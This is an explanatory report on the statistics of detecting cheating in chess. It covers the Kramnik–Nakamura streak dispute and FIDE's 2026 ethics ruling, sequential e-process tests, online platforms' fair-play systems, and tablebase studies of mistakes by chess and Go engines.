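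Some invented numbers show how much that matters. Suppose a player wins 85% of games, and each result is independent. The chance of winning the next 45 in a row is 0.85^45, or about one in 1,500. But a new streak can begin after any game the player fails to win, which happens about 1,500 times in 10,000 games. The player should therefore expect about one streak of 45 or more in that many games, and Nakamura has played tens of thousands online.

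Long streaks are even more common when opponents vary in strength. Suppose the same player wins 95% of 5,000 games against weaker opponents and 75% of 5,000 games against stronger ones. The overall win rate is still 85%. If the player faces the weaker opponents one after another, we should expect about 25 streaks in those games alone. An accuser who used only the average win rate would underestimate how often an honest player has such a streak.

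Shiva Maharaj, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov replied to Kramnik with *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, a Bayesian analysis that put the probability that Nakamura had not cheated at 99.6%. This method starts with the probability of guilt before considering the evidence (the prior), converts it to odds, and multiplies those odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the person is guilty than if they are innocent. They took their prior from an assessment by Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion.

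The result depends heavily on that prior. If the streak is about 40 times as likely from a cheater as from an honest player, a prior of one in 10,000 gives a 99.6% probability of innocence, while a prior of one in 100 gives 71%. A reader who thinks cheating is common in online blitz has no reason to accept the 99.6%, but can't refute it by pointing to the streak either.

Maharaj and his co-authors criticised Kramnik for committing the prosecutor's fallacy by arguing from the rarity of the streak. They also criticised Nakamura's reply that Kramnik was cherry-picking from a very large number of games. In their view, the reply violated the likelihood principle, which holds that only the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis should count.

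Their criticism of Nakamura is weaker. The observed data include all the games outside the streak, which Kramnik could also see. An analyst who uses only the 46 best games discards most of the evidence, including how often Nakamura wins when nothing is unusual. Nakamura's objection is therefore consistent with the likelihood principle if it is read as a demand to calculate the probability of his whole record.

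FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik*, an ethics decision of July 2026, summarises later work on the streaks by FIDE's own experts. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks consistent with normal variation. Regan and Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician, endorsed an earlier analysis by the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal, which Kramnik had attacked. All the experts agreed that Nakamura's streaks did not support a claim of irregular play. Regan also analysed Nakamura's games in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz tournament, and found no evidence of cheating. That check matters more than another streak calculation because it uses the moves, which could have revealed evidence that the results alone don't contain.

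### The case against Kramnik

The July 2026 decision resulted from disciplinary proceedings against Kramnik, whose own match rate had looked suspicious in 2006. From September 2023 he published statistics about other players on social media, often about Titled Tuesday, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he published a list of twelve leading players under that label. He used phrases such as "draw your own conclusions" and usually did not say outright that a named player had cheated.

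Kramnik's targets included the Czech grandmaster David Navara, who described panic attacks and other severe distress, and the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, who died in October 2025 at 29. FIDE's Management Board filed a complaint in November, and the Fair Play Commission added its own in December. The commission mentioned Naroditsky's death but did not claim that Kramnik had caused it.

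According to the commission, Kramnik relied on winning streaks, accuracy, and performance ratings, which estimate a player's strength from results in a particular set of games. Regan, Smerdon and Sonas considered accuracy and performance ratings unreliable as proof of misconduct. Accuracy depends partly on how simple the positions are, as Capablanca's did. Regan also found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games.

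Kramnik answered that he had published facts and asked for investigations, and was not responsible for what other people concluded. He said the experts had misdescribed his method, which looked for "overperforming streaks", runs in which someone does better than expected without necessarily winning every game. He pointed out that every anti-cheating system uses accuracy and that what matters is how it does so. He accused Regan of bias, said that nobody could replicate the commission's analysis, and complained that FIDE had ignored his offers to submit his work for independent review.

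The distinction between winning and overperforming is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem of choosing a streak after seeing the results. One of Kramnik's posts concerned a record of 66-7-5 over five hours of play. That is about 88% of the points from 78 games if five were draws, or 89% if seven were. By the Elo formula, a player rated about 350 points above the opposition should score that much on average. A reader would need the opponents' ratings to know whether the player overperformed at all, and would also need to know how many other sessions Kramnik had looked at to judge whether the result was surprising.

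The experts could not examine his actual procedure because he had not published it in full. He had also declined to answer the commission's questions, arguing that it had no jurisdiction. The three-member ethics chamber therefore gave him the benefit of the doubt on the science, holding that the commission's report could not definitively prove his system unreliable while its components remained undisclosed. According to FIDE's public summary, the case was never meant to settle whether the method was scientifically valid.

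The majority nevertheless found Kramnik's accusations reckless and unjustified. A method can be too poorly supported to justify naming people even if nobody has shown it to be wrong. Kramnik's lacked independent validation, and experts had criticized it substantially. Even if his figures justified a private inquiry, the majority reasoned, they did not justify a public accusation. All three members found him guilty of cyberbullying and of failing in his duty as a role model.

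The chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on the accusation charges. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and that the commission's fragmentary information could not refute Kramnik's model. He also argued that Kramnik had acceptable grounds because other leading players had voiced suspicions. He cited, among other examples, a post in which Caruana said he had little respect for Titled Tuesday because of unchecked cheating.

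Arfa has a point about the fragments, but Caruana's complaint was about the event as a whole. If 5% of the entrants cheat, the starting probability of cheating rises to 5% for every player equally. Another of Arfa's examples did concern a particular player, but it was only the grandmaster Alireza Firouzja's opinion that Naroditsky should be banned.

The chamber banned Kramnik from FIDE competitions and official roles for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do twelve months of unpaid service to the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for four years and a fine of €25,000. According to World Chess, Kramnik said FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns".

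Kramnik appealed within a week. *Kramnik Appeals FIDE Disqualification* (Maksim Aleshin, 2026) reports that he alleged repeated procedural violations. The dispute then went to CAS, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to the news agency RIA Novosti's *Date of CAS Hearing on Kramnik's Appeal Against FIDE Decision Announced* (2026). No ruling had been reported by 5 December. Kramnik has also sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages.

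### Secret methods and the right to contest them

Chess.com, like Kramnik, keeps part of its detection method private. It has a good reason, because some signals are useful only while few people know about them. For example, if cheaters learn that a website watches for switches between windows, they can read the engine's moves from a phone instead.

A test of move quality depends much less on secrecy. Regan has published his formula, but a cheater who wants a lower score still has to play worse moves, which gives up some of the benefit of cheating. A player can still cheat without reaching the threshold. In the earlier example of 250 positions, the standard deviation was 7.9 matches, so a player could take about 39 extra engine moves before reaching 5.00. This is possible because FIDE set the threshold high to protect honest players, and hiding the formula would not prevent it.

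Secrecy can make a false result impossible for the accused to challenge. A player who thinks the z-score is wrong needs to know which games the investigator chose, how many other sets of games the investigator tried, what rating the model assumed, and what probability it assigned to each move. Errors in any of these can make an ordinary performance look suspicious. FIDE's regulations entitle the accused to receive the commission's findings and make statements in reply, but they do not mention the calculation behind the score.

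The ethics chamber was much stricter about ordinary documents. In the Kramnik case it set aside evidence that the parties had supplied only as web links, because a link can break or its contents can change, and a later court might not see the same thing. FIDE's decision calls for evidence with "sufficient assurance of reliability". A z-score that an appeal court can't recalculate has much the same defect, even if a reputable person computed it.

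A federation or website could let an independent expert inspect its secret behavioural signals under a duty of confidentiality. It could also publish how often its test flags players in games that are almost certainly honest, which would tell cheaters little about how to avoid detection. Chess.com's 2022 report on Niemann listed suspect games but did not give the full method used to select them. The ethics chamber later wrote, incorrectly, that no one responsible for the other detection systems uses them to publish data about named individuals.

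Keeping a method secret is easiest to defend when it is only used to decide whom to examine more closely. A wrongly flagged player then loses little, provided the investigators keep the result private. Secrecy is much harder to defend once the score creates a presumption of guilt, because FIDE then asks the player to rebut the score, which is almost impossible without seeing how Regan's model produced it.

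## Detecting occasional engine help over many games

A cheater can benefit from using an engine for only a few moves. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) found that in games between chess programs, one assisted move raised a player's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. By the Elo formula, those gains are worth about 150 and 255 rating points.

Two engine moves in a game barely change a player's total number of matches with the engine. Suppose a player has a 55% chance of matching the engine on each of 40 moves. The number of matches per game then has a standard deviation of about 3.1. If an engine supplies two of the moves, and the player would have found one of them anyway, the game contains one extra match and the z-score rises by only 0.3. The number of extra matches grows in proportion to the number of games, while the standard deviation grows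 with the square root of the number of games, so the expected z-score is 3.2 after 100 such games and reaches FIDE's threshold of 5.00 after about 250.

Pooling that many games also makes it hard for a test that only counts matches to distinguish the cheater from an honest junior whose rating is nine months out of date, as in the earlier example. Over those 250 games, the junior would make 200 extra matches and the cheater would make 250.

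### Good moves after hard positions

Turk and Polson propose looking at when the good moves occur. Regan's z-score ignores this because it is a total. A player with 20 matches in 40 positions gets the same score whether the matches came in the 20 easiest positions or the 20 hardest, although the second pattern would be very odd for a human.

Turk and Polson's method gives every move a complexity score and a quality score. Complexity is the spread of the engine's evaluations of its top few moves, and quality is the centipawn loss with its sign reversed, so that better moves score higher. Honest players' move quality drops when complexity rises. Turk and Polson assume that a player who consults an engine in hard positions will instead play an unusually good move right after complexity jumps.

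We can measure this by plotting the game as a path on a graph, with complexity on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis. When an honest player meets a hard position, the path goes right and down. When the position becomes easy again, the path returns along the same line and encloses no area. With delayed help, the path first goes right, then up and to the left as the good move follows, and then back down to where it started. This loop is counterclockwise, so its area counts as positive, while the area of a clockwise loop counts as negative.

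For complexities c and qualities q, the signed area over a game is, apart from small terms at the two ends,

A = ½ Σ (c_(t−1) · q_t − c_t · q_(t−1)),

where t is the number of the move. Suppose the complexities of four positions are 0, 1, 0, 0, with 0 as the average. An honest player's qualities might be 0, −1, 0, 0, which gives an area of zero. Qualities of 0, 0, 1, 0 put the good move just after the hard position and give +½. If the good move comes first, as in 1, 0, 0, 0, the area is −½. The last two players have the same average quality, so no total of quality alone can distinguish them.

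The one-move delay is the weakest part of the idea. A cheater who gets help in a hard position would normally play the good move in that same position. The qualities would then be 0, 1, 0, 0, and the path would go up and to the right and return along the same line, enclosing no area, as for the honest player. The full test uses six areas, which also involve the move number and the running count of engine matches. But in Turk and Polson's simulations, the area between complexity and quality did nearly as well alone as all six, so the others may not help much. A total that gave extra credit for good moves in hard positions would catch this cheater without using the order of moves.

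### Evidence that accumulates game by game

A single game is too short for a reliable verdict, so the test has to combine many. It starts from a reference set of honest games, 800 in the simulations, and measures how far the areas of each new game lie from the honest average. The game's p-value is the probability that an honest game would be at least this unusual. Turk and Polson convert the p-value into a factor,

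f(p) = (1 − p + p · ln p) / (p · (ln p)²).

A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 4.45, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.64. The e-process starts at 1, and each game multiplies it by that game's factor. If it reaches 1/α, the test flags the player, where α is the highest false-alarm rate the organisers will accept. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100.

The total behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against the player's honesty. Unusual games multiply the stake and ordinary games shrink it. If the player is honest, the factor for each game averages no more than 1, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. (Turk and Polson put the average at 0.964 for ideal p-values. The exact value is 1, which is still low enough.)

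By Ville's inequality, if a running total starts at 1, never becomes negative, and no game is expected to increase it, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, suppose gamblers start with 1 and stop on reaching 100. If more than one in 100 got that far, they would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible when no bet has an expected profit.

An arbiter can therefore check the total after every game and stop at any time. If the arbiter instead recalculated a z-score after every game, every honest player would eventually cross a fixed threshold.

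Turk and Polson trace one simulated match by a heavily assisted player:

| Game | p-value | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.88 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 1.15 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 45.25 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.64 | 28.92 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 1.06 | 30.53 |
| 7 | 0.720 | 0.56 | 17.08 |
| 8 | 0.393 | 0.70 | 11.95 |
| 9 | 0.270 | 0.81 | 9.73 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 172.64 |
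| 11 | 0.011 | 4.15 | 715.58 |
| 12 | 0.491 | 0.64 | 460.27 |

The first three games leave the total at about 2.5. Game 4 raises it to 45, and five mostly ordinary games then bring it below 10. Game 10 takes it past 100, and the test flags the player.

Almost all of the evidence comes from games 4 and 10. The factors for the other eight of the first ten games multiply to about 0.55, so without these two the total would have fallen. Games 4 and 10 have the same factor, 17.75, even though game 10 was much further from the honest average. That factor corresponds to a p-value of 1 in 801, the lowest that a comparison with 800 reference games can produce, so both games were apparently more unusual than any in the reference set.

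An accused player would do best to challenge one of those two games. If an arbiter accepted an innocent explanation for game 4 and removed it, the total would peak at about 40, below the threshold.

### How many assisted moves the test can detect

In the simulations, honest players' moves get worse in complex positions, with some random variation. Fully assisted players' moves get better just after such positions. Partial assistance mixes the two patterns on every move. Turk and Polson ran 400 matches of up to 60 games at each level of assistance, with the threshold at 100.

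The test flagged none of the 400 honest matches, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.75%, still below the promised 1%. When the mix was 70% assisted, the test flagged 98% of the matches, half of them within 14 games. It flagged 46% when the mix was half assisted, a level Turk and Polson call moderate, but only 2.5% at 30% assisted and 0.8% at 15%.

A single game provides little evidence, even when the player had heavy engine help. Given one honest game and one heavily assisted game, the test rated the assisted game as more unusual 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test gets its power from multiplying the weak results of many games.

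The average growth per game gives an advance estimate of how many games the running total needs to reach the threshold of 100. Under heavy assistance, the logarithm of the total rose by 0.313 per game on average, so it should reach ln 100, or about 4.6, in about 15 games, close to the 14 observed. The estimate is much less accurate for moderate assistance. The average rise was only 0.029, which predicts about 158 games, yet almost half of the matches crossed the threshold within 60. The estimate assumes steady growth, but one or two very unusual games can push the total over the threshold early.

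A second set of simulations counted assisted moves directly. Over a match of 40 games with 40 moves each, the test almost never caught players who had help on five or fewer moves per game. It caught 15% of cheaters with eight assisted moves per game, 79% with twelve, and practically all of them with twenty. A player who gains so much from help on one or two moves per game is getting far too little help for this test to detect reliably.

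A player the test doesn't flag may therefore still be cheating. In the simulations, 60 games without a flag would cut the odds of heavy assistance by a factor of about 50, but would hardly change the odds of mild assistance, because the test misses 97.5% of players who receive it. Turk and Polson warn that it would be "a serious misuse" to present the absence of a flag as evidence of innocence.

### Order and totals together

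Turk and Polson also simulated cheaters that ordinary totals could not detect. They took simulated honest games with an accuracy like Carlsen's and reassigned the moves' quality and engine matches among the positions, putting the good ones where they would increase the signed area. The average loss stayed at 4.27 centipawns and the match rate at 47.2%, so Regan's z-score did not change. The order-based test flagged 61% of these cheaters within 40 games, and 0.3% of the honest players.

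A cheater who improves every move a little poses the opposite problem. For both kinds of cheating, Turk and Polson measured how often a test rated a cheater's game as more suspicious than an honest one. The test based on totals always did so for help on every move, but only 49% of the time for the rearranged games, which is no better than guessing. The order-based test did so 95% of the time for the rearranged games, but only 59% of the time for help on every move. A test that combined the two reached 99% for help on every move and 94% for the rearranged games.

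The sizes of these differences probably won't carry over to real chess. A perfect score from one game means the simulated cheater was getting a great deal of help, since real investigators often need many games. The rearranged games are also only lists of numbers. In a real game, a move's quality can't be transferred to a different position, where the available moves may all be worse or all be equally good. The comparison is still a good reason to run both tests, because a cheater who avoids one may fail the other.

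### From simulated players to real ones

Every player in these experiments was synthetic, including the ones with Carlsen's accuracy and the 400 with Nakamura's, none of whom the test flagged. Turk and Polson designed the honest and assisted players to differ in exactly the pattern that the test measures. The results confirm that the test can find this pattern, but nobody knows yet how often real cheaters produce it.

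Honest players may also produce this pattern of good moves following a hard position. Because they plan ahead, solving a difficult position often gives them the next few moves as well, and a complicated exchange tends to end with obvious recaptures. A reference set of the player's own games would include this effect, so the test would treat it as normal. But Turk and Polson also suggest generating the reference games from Regan's model, which chooses each move separately. Those games would lack the effect, so honest planning could look like cheating.

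Using the player's own games also has problems. Turk and Polson found that the calibration settled after a few hundred games, which is a lot for a young player at slow time limits. The player may also have improved, changed openings or switched to faster games since then, and any of these can make honest play look unusual. If the player was already cheating in the reference games, later cheating will look normal.

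The multiplication also relies on the games being independent. Suppose an honest player takes up a sharp new opening that makes every game look slightly unusual. Five games may then each produce a factor of 3, for a product of 243, although they all have the same innocent cause. Ville's inequality doesn't apply here because it requires an honest player's next factor to average at most 1 given everything that has already happened. Turk and Polson acknowledge that tiredness and momentum can link games, and they suggest calculating each p-value in light of the earlier games, but they haven't tested this.

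The guarantee also covers only one player. If organisers monitor 10,000 honest players with a threshold of 100, they can expect up to 100 false flags. Organisers who judge each player separately therefore need to correct for the number of players, although Turk and Polson write that the monitor needs no such correction. Raising the threshold to one million would keep the chance of any false flag among the 10,000 at 1% or less. At the growth rate in the simulations, a heavily assisted player would then reach the threshold after about 44 games, up from 15.

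### What chess websites use besides moves

Online platforms can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the quality of the moves, such as thinking time. People usually recapture a piece at once and think longer about a hard decision, whereas someone copying moves from another device may take about the same time for both. The chess site Lichess uses detection software that analyzes the time spent on each move along with the moves. According to a post in the site's forum thread *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?*, a program called Irwin searches for play typical of engines, and another called Kaladin searches for play that is out of character for the person.

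Chess.com combines more than 100 features of a player's games with behavioural evidence and account data, according to its guide, *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. The non-game evidence is particularly useful against occasional cheating, because getting help with two moves may leave traces outside the game even though it adds little to a z-score.

Most players these websites catch are probably not the careful ones. Chess.com's monthly bulletin *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026) lists 148,623 accounts closed for fair-play violations in June 2026, compared with about 105,000 a month in early 2025. The company's January *Fair Play Update* (2026) put that month's closures at 152,000, or 0.52% of active users. Some closures are for losing on purpose to get easier opponents. Software makes 85 to 90% of the closures without human review, and Chess.com reserves these automatic bans for the clearest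 cases. The closure rate is therefore a poor measure of how many players use engine help once or twice a game.

Lichess' *End of Year Update 2025* (2025) reports 185,997 complaints about cheating and 191,508 fair-play actions by moderators. It also reports 124,042 closed accounts, but these were closed for offences of every kind, so the number isn't comparable with Chess.com's.

Chess.com says it deliberately accepts a small number of false positives, because a much stricter threshold would leave tens of thousands of cheaters on the site. In the first three months of 2025 it closed about 314,000 accounts, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56. This figure doesn't measure how many innocent players it banned, because some of them may not have appealed, and those who did had to convince the same company without seeing how its system had reached the result.

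Titled players get a more cautious procedure, because strong play from them is not suspicious by itself. *Titled Review Process Explained* (Korley, 2025) describes how, in the most prominent cases, a committee of eight analysts hears arguments for and against closing the account, which stays open unless they vote unanimously to close it. This protects honest players but also makes it harder to close cheaters' accounts. If the analysts voted independently and each recognised a cheater 90% of the time, all eight would vote to close a cheater's account only 43% of the time. They discuss the cases, so their votes are not independent, but one doubtful analyst can still keep a cheater's account open. Of the accounts closed in June 2026, 18 belonged to titled players.

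Chess.com also watches players in events with prize money. Since September 2025, they have had to use its monitoring software, Proctor, usually with two cameras, and staff may ask to see the room and the computer's display settings. Chess.com's November *Fair Play Update* (2025) reports significantly fewer instances of cheating in these events since then, but gives no numbers. The fall suggests that Proctor deterred some cheaters, because better detection alone should have increased the number of cases. Others may have found ways to hide their help from the cameras.

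## Counting engine mistakes in solved endgames

Investigators who look for chess cheats treat the engine's evaluations as correct. That works well enough when the suspect is human, but counting the engine's own mistakes requires a standard that doesn't depend on an engine's evaluations. Tablebases provide one. They give exact results for positions with few pieces, and the programs that build them don't need to play chess well.

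### Working backwards from checkmate

To build the table for king and rook against king, a program lists every legal position and marks the ones that are checkmate. It then works backward from those. If a player can move to a position that is already lost for the opponent, the player is winning. If all of a player's moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, the player is losing. The program repeats these two rules until it finds no new wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws because neither side can force checkmate.

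Some moves lead to positions in other tables, which must be built first. A capture leads to a table with fewer pieces. A promotion replaces a pawn with another piece, so tables without pawns have to come before those with one pawn, and so on.

Tablebase results are exact because no step involves an estimate. However, tablebases ignore castling, which hardly matters with so few pieces, and some also ignore the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

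Complete tables cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, or about 420 trillion positions. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (revoof) announced the first free set, by the programmers Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man. Eight pieces allow almost 100 times as many positions. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece table, built by Marc Bourzutschky, for positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, which leads to a seven-piece position whose result is already known, so Bourzutschky could skip most of the other eight-piece tables. His table takes up 63 tebibytes and holds only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions. These make up about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach, probably because every game starts with eight such pairs of pawns.

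De Man has written a program that could build the full set of 2,520 eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. Posting as syzygy in the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (Koistinen, 2026), he estimated that a single machine would need many decades and said he did not expect anyone to complete the set before the end of 2030.

### Losing evaluation and losing the result

With a tablebase, a mistake can be defined exactly, as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used this definition to test Leela. A player in a lost position can't make a mistake in this sense, because the result can't get worse.

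Centipawn loss measures how much a move lowers an engine's evaluation, which can happen without changing the result of the game. Suppose White has a king, queen and rook against a lone king, and lets Black take the rook. An engine that evaluates positions by material would record a loss of about 500 centipawns. But a king and queen still win against a lone king, so losing the rook doesn't count as a mistake when mistakes are judged by the result.

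Leela's evaluations can also rank a drawing move above a winning one. In one position from the Leela study, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn two squares, while moving the king to b3 only draws. On the scale from −1 to +1, Leela's network gave White 0.146 after the king move and 0.105 after the pawn move. Scoring the moves by these evaluations would penalize White for the winning move but not for the drawing one.

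Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) used the same definition to study human players in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They argued that an engine may rate one move above another even though both lead to the same result, so choosing the lower-rated move doesn't prove that a player erred.

The definition does not count delaying a win as a mistake. An engine could move its king back and forth in a won position without ever winning, and none of its moves would count as mistakes as long as each kept the win available. Haque and colleagues left open how often Leela delays a win like this, and how often the 50-move rule would then turn the win into a draw.

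### Leela's mistakes with three to five pieces

The 2021 Leela study tested version 0.27 of the program with two networks. The weak one came from early in training, after 60 updates. The strong one was the best of its series up to May 2021. Leela chose one move in every position of nine endgames, except those where a mistake was impossible. It played either the network's top-ranked move, without searching, or the move selected by a search of 400, 800 or 1,600 visits.

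The table adds up the mistakes that Haque's thesis of the same name (2021) reports for the six four-piece endgames, which contain 20.6 million of these positions.

| Visits | Weak network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 47,581 (0.23%) |
| 400 | 171,936 (0.83%) | 714 (0.0035%) |
| 800 | 115,659 (0.56%) | 249 (0.0012%) |
| 1,600 | 79,991 (0.39%) | 89 (0.0004%) |

Search cut the strong network's mistakes by a factor of more than 500. But the weak network made more mistakes with 1,600 visits than the strong one did without search, so search couldn't make up for poor training. In the three-piece endgames, the strong network made five mistakes in 54,031 positions without search and none with it.

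These searches are tiny compared with those in a match. AlphaZero's 2017 hardware would have completed 1,600 visits in a fiftieth of a second, so Leela should make even fewer mistakes in these endings under match conditions.

Without search, the strong network did worst on positions whose distance from checkmate was rare, even when the win was short. Its training may have included too few such positions, but Haque did not count them. Search removed most of the mistakes in positions with short wins.

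Haque also tested a 1% sample of positions from one five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen. The strong network made mistakes in 1.86% of positions on its own and in 0.028% with 1,600 visits. The second figure is about 65 times the four-piece rate. The increase could come from the extra piece, from the choice of ending, which Haque picked partly for its difficulty, or from both.

### When search replaces a right move with a wrong one

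In 19 of the four-piece positions, the strong network's first choice was correct, but Leela chose a wrong move after 400, 800 and 1,600 visits. These are about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 visits.

In one of them, the ending with pawns on d2 and g7, the network slightly preferred the winning pawn move, giving it a probability of 35.6% against 34.8% for the drawing king move. As visits increase, a move's average evaluation counts for more in Leela's search than the network's initial preference. The positions soon after the pawn move look almost level. White's advantage becomes clear only 15 half-moves into the line, when both pawns have queened and White wins Black's queen with a series of checks. The evaluation jumped when the search reached those positions, at about 2,200 visits, and Leela chose the pawn move from 2,700 visits on.

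Sometimes the error lasts much longer. The five-piece sample contained 27 positions where search replaced a correct first choice with a wrong move. In one, Leela's top choice was a winning move for the first 36 visits, then a drawing move until 80,187 visits. A judge who checked the engine by giving it more time would have seen the same wrong move at 400, 800 and 1,600 visits, and might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

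### Stockfish and Leela compared

In 2023, Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela 0.29 on more varied endgames. They included all of the won and drawn positions in seven four-piece endings, and 1% of those in six five-piece endings where Black has only a king and a pawn. These are the totals for the two networks without search:

| Pieces | Positions | Stockfish's mistakes | Leela's mistakes |
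|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 9,948,236 | 146,962 (1.48%) | 87,236 (0.88%) |
| Five | 8,275,235 | 135,164 (1.63%) | 140,263 (1.69%) |

Leela was clearly better with four pieces. With five pieces, the two engines nearly tied overall, but the results varied widely between endings. Stockfish made 83,196 of its 135,164 mistakes in one ending, bishop and knight against pawn. In the other five endings combined, it made 51,968 mistakes, while Leela made 85,060. A different choice of endings could easily have changed which engine made fewer mistakes.

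People would probably notice some of Stockfish's mistakes. With queen and rook against pawn, 87% of its mistakes in won positions came when White was attacking Black's last pawn, compared with 57.5% of its correct moves. Sadmine and colleagues point out that human players usually take that pawn.

The comparison may be unfair to Stockfish. To make the engines equally strong, the study set both to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting then offered. Stockfish was much stronger without this limit, and according to Haque, its lower skill levels sometimes deliberately choose weaker moves. Some of Stockfish's recorded mistakes may therefore come from the handicap.

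Leela's error rate also depends on the network and setting used, so quoting one figure for Leela in general would be misleading. In queen against queen, its network made mistakes in 0.96% of positions in the newer study, compared with 0.15% in the 2021 study. The two studies selected positions slightly differently, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the newer one used a lower-rated network.

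When each engine searched 400 positions, both improved greatly, and Leela stayed ahead. However, Sadmine and colleagues ran this test only on four sets of positions where the networks had differed most, and Leela had been better in all of them. Having both engines search the same number of positions also favours Leela, because Stockfish is designed to search many more than Leela in the same time.

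### Evidence from newer tests

No one seems to have published a repeat of these counts with current versions such as Stockfish 19. Matches give a rough idea of how much endgame mistakes affect an engine's results. In *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish* (Jouni), Stockfish played 38,184 fast games against a copy of itself that could look up every seven-piece position. The version without tables won 9,725 games and lost 9,920, a disadvantage of about two rating points. A test with six-piece tables in *Tablebase suggestion* (Jouni and syzygy, 2026) found a disadvantage of about one point over 50,000 games, which is within the margin of error. Stockfish evidently loses very little strength by playing these endings without tables.

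Go engines have more trouble with exactly solved positions. A Go board fills up during play, so a program can't tabulate endgames with only a few pieces left. But some late positions divide into separate regions, and a solver can analyse each region exactly and combine the results. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such positions to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. On 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames, KataGo's strong network chose a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. Raising the limit towards 102,400 visits first improved the success rate and then lowered it.

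In one problem, KataGo had not found the only winning move after 200,000 visits and put its chance of winning at 30 to 34%, when the true figure was 100%. The problems are unusually hard, but KataGo also failed in some easier positions. It lost 11 of 120 games against the solver that started from positions it could win by half a point (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*).

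### Difficulty and skill in human play

Both engines and people make more mistakes in some endings than in others. Anderson and colleagues took 24.6 million moves from amateurs' online games, most of them very fast, and 880,000 moves from international tournaments. All came from positions where a mistake was possible and at most six pieces remained, so a tablebase could grade every move.

They measured a position's difficulty by its "blunder potential", β, which is the share of legal moves that are mistakes. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular mistake. The chance of a mistake is then

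β / (c − (c − 1)β).

This formula fits the data well with c at about 15 for the online players and about 100 for the tournament players. If half of the legal moves are mistakes, the formula gives an online player a 6.3% chance of making one and a tournament player a 1.0% chance. If nine in ten are mistakes, the chances rise to 38% and 8.3%, so a tournament player in the harder position errs more often than an online player in the easier one.

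Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict mistakes in a sample of online moves where half were mistakes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Blunder potential alone gave 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. A fuller set of difficulty measures, which also included the opponent's possible replies, reached 75%, and adding ratings and time did not improve on that.

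Skill still matters when everyone faces the same position. Ratings alone predicted mistakes with 62% accuracy in 25 positions that online players had often misplayed. But in a few common positions, stronger amateurs made more mistakes than weaker ones, and the study found no explanation.

The study is a reason to compare engines' error rates only on the same positions, because a weak engine tested on easy endings can have a lower rate than a strong engine tested on hard ones.

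### Beyond the solved positions

An error rate from these endings can't be used as an estimate for the whole game, because the rate varies too much even within them. Without search, Stockfish made a mistake in 0.09% of drawn positions with queen and bishop against pawn, and in 9.6% of those with queen against rook. If the rate can differ by a factor of about 100 among positions with five pieces or fewer, no single figure can be applied to positions with 25.

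The samples are also unlike real games, because the engine studies gave every position the same weight, including many that no sensible game would reach. Leela's developers also use tablebases to correct its training data, so its network may have learned some of the endgame answers in advance, whereas no such corrections were available for the middlegame.

Engines could do better or worse with more pieces on the board. In the middlegame, a search can rarely reach positions with known results, so the engine relies more on its evaluation. But a level middlegame may offer many moves that keep the draw, and an engine that can't tell which is best would make no mistake by playing any of them. Blunder potential would measure how dangerous such a position is, but calculating it requires the exact result after every legal move.

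AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. Perfect play from the starting position always leads to the same result, so the engines must have made mistakes in some of those games. We can't tell from the scores alone which moves were wrong.

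## Finding engine errors through contradictions

Tablebases expose an engine's mistakes only in positions with few pieces. In other positions, a judge who doesn't know the right answer can still prove an engine wrong by getting two answers from it that can't both be correct.

Suppose it is White's move and an engine gives White a 0.70 probability of winning. The judge swaps the two sides, so that Black has exactly the position White had, and the engine gives Black a 0.45 probability of winning. The two probabilities should be equal, but they differ by 0.25, so at least one of them must be off by 0.125 or more.

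The real errors may be much larger. Under perfect play, White either wins or doesn't, so the right number is 1 or 0. If White wins, the engine's answers are off by 0.30 and 0.55. An engine that answered 0.45 both times would be off by 0.55 each time, but the judge would find no contradiction.

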